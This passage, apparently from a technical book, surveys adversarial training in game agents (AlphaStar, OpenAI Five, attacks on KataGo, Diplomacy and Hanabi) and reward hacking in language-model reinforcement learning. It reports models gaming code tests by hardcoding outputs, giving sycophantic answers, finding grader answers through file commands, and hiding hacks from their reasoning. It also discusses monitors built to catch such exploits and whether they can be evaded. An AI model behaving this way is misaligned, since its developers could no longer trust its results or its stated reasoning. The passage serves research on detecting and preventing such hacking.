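DeepMind tested the league's design in shorter experiments with one map and one race. It measured the main agents' Elo rating and how well each league did against the others when all of them used their best mixture of players. A high score on the second measure means a league is hard to exploit.

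| League | Main agents' Elo | Score of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

The exploiters made the main agents stronger and the league harder to exploit. However, the opponents used to measure Elo included 20 league exploiters from the full training run, so agents that had trained with league exploiters were better prepared for the test. Exploiters also used a lot of hardware. Each agent in the full league used the same amount, so three quarters of it went to exploiters, which never played against the public.

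A second experiment used only main agents and varied how they chose their opponents. To measure forgetting, DeepMind took each agent's lowest win rate against any past version and averaged it over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Win rate against the hardest past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current agents and hard past versions, half each | 1540 | About 70% |
| Current agents only | 1519 | 46% |
| Hard past versions only | 1273 | About 70% |
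| All past versions equally | 1143 | About 70% |

Pure self-play produced almost as high a rating as mixing self-play with games against past versions, but the agent typically lost more than half its games against at least one earlier version of itself. Training only against past versions prevented this but made learning much slower. The mixture avoided both problems, which supports OpenAI's decision to combine the two kinds of opponent, although OpenAI used past versions in a smaller share of games.

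### Tests against people

OpenAI opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days in April 2019, partly to see whether creative players could find a way to beat it consistently. Only 29 of 3,193 teams beat it, winning 42 of 7,257 games. Berner and colleagues counted abandoned games as wins for OpenAI Five because people often quit when they were losing, or even before the match began if the choice of heroes was unfavourable, though a few probably quit for technical or personal reasons. Leaving out the abandoned games lowers its win rate from 99.4% to 99.0%.

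If players had found a reliable trick and shared it, OpenAI Five would probably have lost far more often. But they had only four days and could not practise against their own copy of the agent.

AlphaStar's anonymous matches provide even less evidence about exploitation, because nobody could prepare for them. DeepMind stopped an earlier test after players worked out which accounts were AlphaStar's, and used several accounts for the final test.

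The exploiters' record during training is more informative. Over the 44 days, main exploiters became less successful, and the main agents did better against 17 strategies from agents trained outside the league. This suggests that the main agents had become more robust. But each exploiter had limited time to find a weakness while its targets kept changing, whereas an outside attacker could train without a time limit against a finished agent.

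Researchers have run this harder test on other game agents by freezing an agent and training a new one to beat it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this test in the fighting game Street Fighter, where the new agent's win rate was used to estimate how exploitable the frozen agent was. An agent trained in the single-player game was easier to exploit than almost all of those trained against opponents, but it was still difficult to produce agents that were hard to exploit with the existing competitive methods.

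### Adversaries that beat KataGo

The best-known test of this kind used KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned through self-play and was far better than any human professional. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained agents, called adversaries, to beat a frozen copy of it.

An adversary could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but it had no access to the network's parameters. It started from random play and trained first against an early, weak version of KataGo, then against stronger versions, and finally against versions that searched more positions before each move. It learned only from its own moves because it was being trained to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

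The first adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a second adversary against the repaired version of KataGo. This adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

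| Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. KataGo already plays well above the level of the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move, and searching 10 million can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. More search therefore reduced the problem but was too slow to be practical.

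Training this adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateur players, but amateurs can beat the adversary, which is another rock-paper-scissors cycle. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo had apparently not seen enough of these positions in self-play to learn how to judge them. Both players in self-play have the same weaknesses, so a player that can't attack a ring doesn't force its opponent to learn to defend one.

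### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, they had a version that beat the original adversary in all 50 games while searching only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against KataGo's updated networks. Using a slightly different ring attack, it won 47% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

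*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) retested this defence and tried two others. One was nine rounds of training in which an adversary learned to beat the program and the program then learned to resist it. The other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's network design had caused the weakness.

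| Program | Defence | Adversary's win rate | Positions searched per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Training on ring positions | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Training on ring positions | 91%, with a different trick | 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Also trained on the two attacks above | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Repeated attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
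| KataGo after nine rounds | Repeated attack and defence | 81%, new adversary | 512 |
| New program | Different network design | 78% | 65,536 |

These attacks beat every defence, and all but one used some form of ring. The exception was a trick in which KataGo gave away two stones and then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The adversaries play so poorly overall that a robust program should beat them almost every time, so losing even 42% of games is a serious failure.

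The defences did make attacks harder. The ring adversary that beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 positions won only 27% at 65,536, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The new adversary in the table won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 positions but only 4% at 4,096, where its training stalled. The original adversary had won 97% of games against undefended KataGo at 4,096 positions.

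The nine-round experiment resembles AlphaStar's contest between main agents and main exploiters, except that each Go adversary continued from the previous one, whereas AlphaStar's main exploiters started again after each attack. This may be why all nine adversaries used variations on the ring. Tseng and colleagues suggest that larger populations of agents might find more varied attacks, but they did not test a league. They identify the computing needed to find attacks as the main obstacle, since the attacking phases used 18 times as much as the defending ones.

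KataGo learned to resist each known attack fairly easily, but it remained vulnerable to variations that people would consider nearly the same. A defence that beats the attackers used in its training may therefore still fail against a new attacker trained against the finished defence.

### Attackers and defenders for language models

Developers can also train one language model, the attacker, to find flaws and another, the defender, to resist or detect them. This training is useful only if the defender has some way to succeed. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) warns that an attacker with enough freedom to set the problems may have a strategy that works whatever the defender does. For example, the attacker could pick a number at random and ask the defender to guess it. More training would make the attacker better at setting such problems without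 teaching the defender anything.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) restricts the attacker to flaws in the reward model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The attacker, called the Hacker, is a language model that tries to write answers that the reward model scores higher than they deserve. The defender, called the Auditor, is a small network that tries to recognise those answers. The reward model stays frozen.

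The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations instead of the text and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine. The Hacker's reward is

r + 0.5 · log A

minus a KL penalty. Suppose two answers both have a score r of 2. If the Auditor gives the first a 90% chance of being genuine, the Hacker earns about 1.95, and if it gives the second a 10% chance, the Hacker earns 0.85. The Hacker therefore gains most from exploits that the Auditor does not recognise.

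The Auditor needs labelled examples to learn from. Its genuine examples are answers that people preferred. Choosing exploits is harder, because some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may be good. Beigi and colleagues calculate

S = (1 − C) · G

where G is how far the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred one, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C measures whether the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred answer does, in the reward model's activations. If the rejected, preferred and Hacker's answers score 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, then G = 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. With C = 0.9, S is only 0.05, but with C = 0.2 it is 0.4, and the answer is more likely to be an exploit.

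The Auditor also trains on a store of exploits it previously failed to catch, and removes those it now recognises easily. Without this store, it could forget old exploits while learning to detect new ones. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar trained against past opponents for the same reason.

In the second stage, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train a new model with the reward

r · A^γ

where γ is 2 or 3, depending on the task. With γ = 2, an answer keeps 81% of its score if A is 0.9 and only 4% if A is 0.2.

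These results are for Llama-3.1-8B, one of three small models tested. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing visible tests by methods such as writing the expected outputs into the code.

| Training | Sycophancy | Answer length | Code gaming | Problems solved on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 tokens | 3.8% | 31.6% |
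| Ordinary reward | 67.6% | 341 tokens | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Ordinary reward with KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 tokens | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 tokens | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Reward adjusted by the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 tokens | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor reduced all three kinds of hacking without making the model worse at programming. It also did better than retraining the reward model on the same attacks, so the benefit did not come only from having examples of exploits. But the model still gamed the tests almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning.

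### Exploits and attackers the Auditor has not met

Beigi and colleagues tested whether an Auditor trained on one kind of exploit could detect another. They measured the probability that the Auditor would rate a random genuine answer above a random exploit, so guessing would score 50%. An Auditor trained on code gaming scored 84% on it. Auditors trained on sycophancy and on excessive length scored only 58% and 55% on code gaming, although each scored about 75% or higher on the exploit the other was trained on.

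The attacks carried over to other kinds of exploit more easily. Training a Hacker only on code gaming also raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%. An Auditor that has seen only one kind of exploit may therefore miss others that the same training encourages.

Another test used exploits whose activations pointed in the direction that usually indicates a good answer, and genuine answers whose activations did not. The Auditor's average score fell only from 82% to 79%, so it was not relying on that one clue. But these examples were fixed, and KataGo also handled fixed attacks well.

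The second stage is a partial test against a new attacker, because the model being trained can earn more reward by finding exploits that the frozen Auditor misses. Beigi and colleagues expect the Auditor to withstand this, since the model is under less pressure to evade it than the Hacker was. One of their comparisons supports the idea that the pressure is weaker, as a Hacker trained on the second-stage reward produced verified exploits at a rate of 0.44, compared with 0.71 for the usual Hacker reward.

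They do not report freezing the finished Auditor and training a new Hacker specifically to evade it, which is the kind of test that defeated KataGo's defences. The Go results give reason to expect that such a Hacker would find some exploits, but they don't show how many or how much effort that would take. The method also needs to read a reward model's internal activations, so it does not apply directly to a coding agent graded only by a test suite.

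An Auditor used during training may not need to withstand every attacker. Developers control how long the model trains and how far it can move from its starting point, so during that run the Auditor only has to make exploits harder to find than good answers. A publicly released model needs stronger protection because outsiders can look for weaknesses for as long as it is available.

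## Human data as a limit on what agents learn

Limiting how far a policy can move from its starting point is one way to stop it from learning exploits. AlphaStar learned from human games first and had a limit of this kind, but mainly to help it find good strategies. StarCraft II allows so many strategies that an agent starting from random play would almost never find a good one.

### AlphaStar's three uses of human games

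DeepMind first trained a network for each race to imitate human players. It also summarized the player's strategy in every replay by listing the first 20 units and buildings, along with everything the player had made during the game. The network usually received this summary as an extra input, so it learned to carry out many plans. Further training on 16,000 games won by very strong players raised its win rate against the game's built-in Elite bot from 87% to 96%.

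During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty then discouraged AlphaStar from choosing actions with different probabilities from the imitating network.

The third use of human data was to reward the main agents for matching a strategy summary picked at random from the human replays. For the build order, the reward depended on the edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. If the human built A, B, C, D and the agent built A, C, D, the distance is 1. A similar reward compared the lists of everything the human and the agent made. Each reward was active only 25% of the time, and in matches against people the agent chose its own strategy.

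Vinyals and colleagues explain why the agent needed this help. If an agent that fights well with ground units tries flying units, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training will discourage flying units before the agent learns to use them well. A reward for following human plans keeps the agent practising with them.

DeepMind tested these uses of human data in short experiments like those on the league:

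| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human plans | 1540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts is rated 0 and the game's Very Easy bot is rated 418, so the agent without human data could barely play. Imitation made the largest difference. Reinforcement learning then added 464 points when a KL penalty limited how far the agent could move from human play, but only 84 without the penalty.

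Agents might still learn StarCraft without human data if given a longer run or a hand-made reward. The test may also have favoured agents that had learned from human games, because the opponents had done the same.

Human data also seems to have kept AlphaStar from using some unfair advantages. Its interface let it select groups of units more flexibly than a person can. Vinyals and colleagues write that it did not appear to exploit this, and they credit the human data. DeepMind also cites imitation as one reason an earlier version averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for the professional player MaNa.

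### Strong play without human games

OpenAI Five used almost no human play data, but human knowledge still entered its training through the hand-made rewards. These specified goals without showing how a person would pursue them, so OpenAI Five was freer than AlphaStar to develop its own style.

Agents can learn some complex games without human data or shaped rewards. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA this way on a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy. It averaged 87% against top human players over 26 games. DORA could calculate the exact result of any set of moves and look one turn ahead, which AlphaStar and OpenAI Five could not do.

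All these agents played against people, and wrong expectations about the other player do less harm in competition than in cooperation. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. In a competitive game, an agent picks the option that guarantees it 3 against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, it picks the option that gets it 8 with a perfect partner, but it gets only 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

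In a balanced two-player zero-sum game, an agent that has reached an equilibrium will not lose on average, whoever it plays. Dota 2 is close to this case, because a single policy controls each team. An agent that has to cooperate has no such guarantee, because there may be many equally good ways to coordinate and its partner may know only one.

### Conventions in Diplomacy

The full game of Diplomacy has seven players, who compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They move simultaneously, and a unit usually needs another's support to win a battle. Only one player can win outright, but players need allies to make much progress. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they must signal their intentions through their moves.

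Bakhtin's team also trained DORA on this version. They then played one agent against six copies of another, so equally good players would each score 14.3%. One of the opponents, SearchBot, was an earlier agent based on human games.

| One agent | Six copies of | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
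| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored slightly below average when playing among the human-like agents, while SearchBot did far worse among copies of DORA. Two DORA agents trained in the same way from different random starting points each did badly among copies of the other, which is the clearest sign of incompatible conventions. An order to support an attack is useless unless the ally makes exactly that attack, so a population can settle on conventions that outsiders do not share.

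The agent that started from human games did much better among human-like players. But its developers got their best results when they kept using the original human-based network to propose moves throughout training and stopped training early. Starting from human games was apparently not enough to keep the agent compatible with human play.

A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added a penalty for leaving human play. Each player i in the training games maximises

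uᵢ − λ · KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

where uᵢ is its ordinary reward, πᵢ its policy, τᵢ a policy that imitates humans, and λ the strength of the penalty. An earlier paper, *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), had found that λ = 0.1 predicted human moves as accurately as imitation did, while playing much better.

The new agent, Diplodocus, assumes that other players have a range of λ values but uses a very small one for its own moves. It therefore expects others to play roughly as people do, and looks for the best reply. These are its results against a mixture of other programs and in a tournament where each game had one agent and six people:

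| Agent | Use of human data | Score among programs | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% | Not tested |
| BRBot | Trained to respond to imitated humans | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Weaker penalty | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | Stronger penalty | 28% | 27% |

Using human games only as a starting point raised the score by just two points. DNVI's moves became less like human moves as training continued, while Diplodocus-High improved and still predicted human moves well. In the tournament, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games, and DORA ranked 32nd. Each agent played only 50 games, so Diplodocus's lead over BRBot and the best humans is uncertain, but its lead over DORA is large.

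Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. One noticed that DORA, playing Turkey, repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack. It apparently did not account for people taking revenge even when that was a poor move. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to work with.

### Hanabi and Overcooked

Hanabi is a fully cooperative card game. Players see everyone's cards except their own and have to play their cards in the right order, using a limited number of hints. A perfect score is 25, and three mistakes reduce the score to zero. Partners need conventions, because a hint about a card's colour can also mean "play this now".

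Programs trained by self-play are nearly perfect with copies of themselves. But one such agent, in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed only in the random numbers used in training. People are harder partners. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built stand-ins for them by imitating over 100,000 two-player games and then improving the result through self-play with a KL penalty. They paired these stand-ins with agents that had seen at most 1,858 human games:

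| Agent | Average score with human-like partners |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 |
| Self-play, no human data | 10.16 |
| Imitation, then self-play with a KL penalty | 12.76 |
| Trained with an imitation of humans as its partner | 19.41 |
| Off-belief learning, no human data | 21.04 |
| The stand-ins with each other | 22.76 |

Off-belief learning trains an agent to rely on what a hint literally reveals, without assuming that its partner shares any convention. Its success shows that agents can avoid private conventions without human data. Training with human data can work slightly better when there is enough of it. An agent whose training partner had imitated the full collection of games scored 22.59.

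Dizdarević and colleagues also trained a three-player stand-in without the KL penalty. The imitating policy it started from scored 18.92 with two human-like partners, but after self-play it scored only 6.93. This drop exaggerates the loss of conventions, because the agent also became worse with copies of itself, scoring 3.99. The researchers kept the other training settings fixed, and they note that the collapse does not occur with different settings.

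In the cooking game Overcooked, self-play agents fail more visibly. Carroll and colleagues describe one that used only the top pot and stood waiting while its human partner filled the bottom one. Others relied on everyone moving round the kitchen in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In a study with 60 people, agents trained alongside a simple model that imitated human play scored significantly higher than self-play agents.

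Carroll and colleagues suggested that training across many kitchens might recover much of this loss without human data. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent without human data, using varied partners and kitchens. When it played with 73 people in kitchens it had never practised in, it earned more than any of the five other methods tested. Human data therefore seems to be one of several ways to stop agents from depending on a particular partner's habits.

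### The KL penalty in language models

Pretraining serves the same purpose for a language model as replays did for AlphaStar. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote in 2022 that agents inventing their own language through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English. A pretrained model starts with English and many human habits of explanation and reasoning, but it does not learn every convention well enough to use it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 5.43 with the two-player Hanabi stand-ins, and 9.91 when its instructions described the players' conventions.

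During reinforcement learning, developers can hold the model near this starting point by maximising

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

Here y is an answer sampled from the current policy π, r is its reward and π₀ is the starting model. The policy that maximises this expression is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

The starting model's probability for each answer is multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses the same rule to choose moves in Hanabi. It adds a penalty because an agent trained with an imperfect imitation of a person may learn odd actions that work with the imitation but would confuse a real partner. A language model can exploit a reward model's errors in much the same way.

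The formula shows when the penalty can prevent this. Suppose a hack earns 1 more than an honest answer. After training to the optimum, the model would hack at these rates:

| β | Starting model hacks once in a million attempts | Starting model hacks once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0007% | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 99.6% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | Nearly 100% |

A strong penalty suppresses rare hacks but has much less effect on common ones. It would also suppress an original, correct solution as much as a hack that was equally rare and earned the same reward.

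A weak penalty prevents very little. Deng and colleagues used β = 0.001 in their loophole experiment, and the model still learned to hack. Under the formula, the penalty for always giving an answer that the starting model gives once in a million attempts is 0.001 × log(1,000,000) ≈ 0.014, far less than a reward of 1. The researchers did not vary β, so their result does not show how well a stronger penalty would have worked.

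In Beigi and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, adding a KL penalty removed about a quarter of the increase in code gaming and about 40% of the increase in sycophancy. It also removed about 40% of the improvement on hidden programming tests, so in this case the penalty limited real learning about as much as it limited hacking.

The direction of a model's change may matter as well as the distance. Deng and colleagues compared the main direction in which the network's parameters had changed at steps 20 and 80. In a run without hacking, the two directions had an average similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. In the hacking run, the average was about 0.2 lower, and the similarity fell below 0.1 in some layers. This would explain why restricting the direction of training worked as a remedy.

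The penalty has another weakness for agents with tools. A starting model already gives a high probability to ordinary commands, such as listing the files in a folder and opening one of them. An agent that finds the grader's answers this way receives almost no penalty, even though the result is very different from doing the task. This fits Laidlaw and colleagues' finding that penalising actions alone is not the best remedy.

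### Dropping the penalty and readable reasoning

Some developers leave the penalty out when a program checks the answers, because there is no learned judge to exploit and long training is meant to take the model beyond what it could do at the start. Liu and colleagues' method for training teams of models omits it. But a large drift can be a warning sign, as it was when accuracy collapsed in Singh and colleagues' experiment with step rewards.

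Without a KL penalty, a reward for correct answers does not train a model to keep its reasoning readable. A weak penalty may not be enough. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a KL penalty, but the model's reasoning still mixed languages and was often hard to follow. Partly in response, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language when it trained the full R1 model.

However, the honest-sounding hacks in Golechha and colleagues' runs suggest that a stronger pull towards ordinary text can make a model's reasoning less informative. The model can lower its KL penalty without losing reward by leaving out any mention of a hack.
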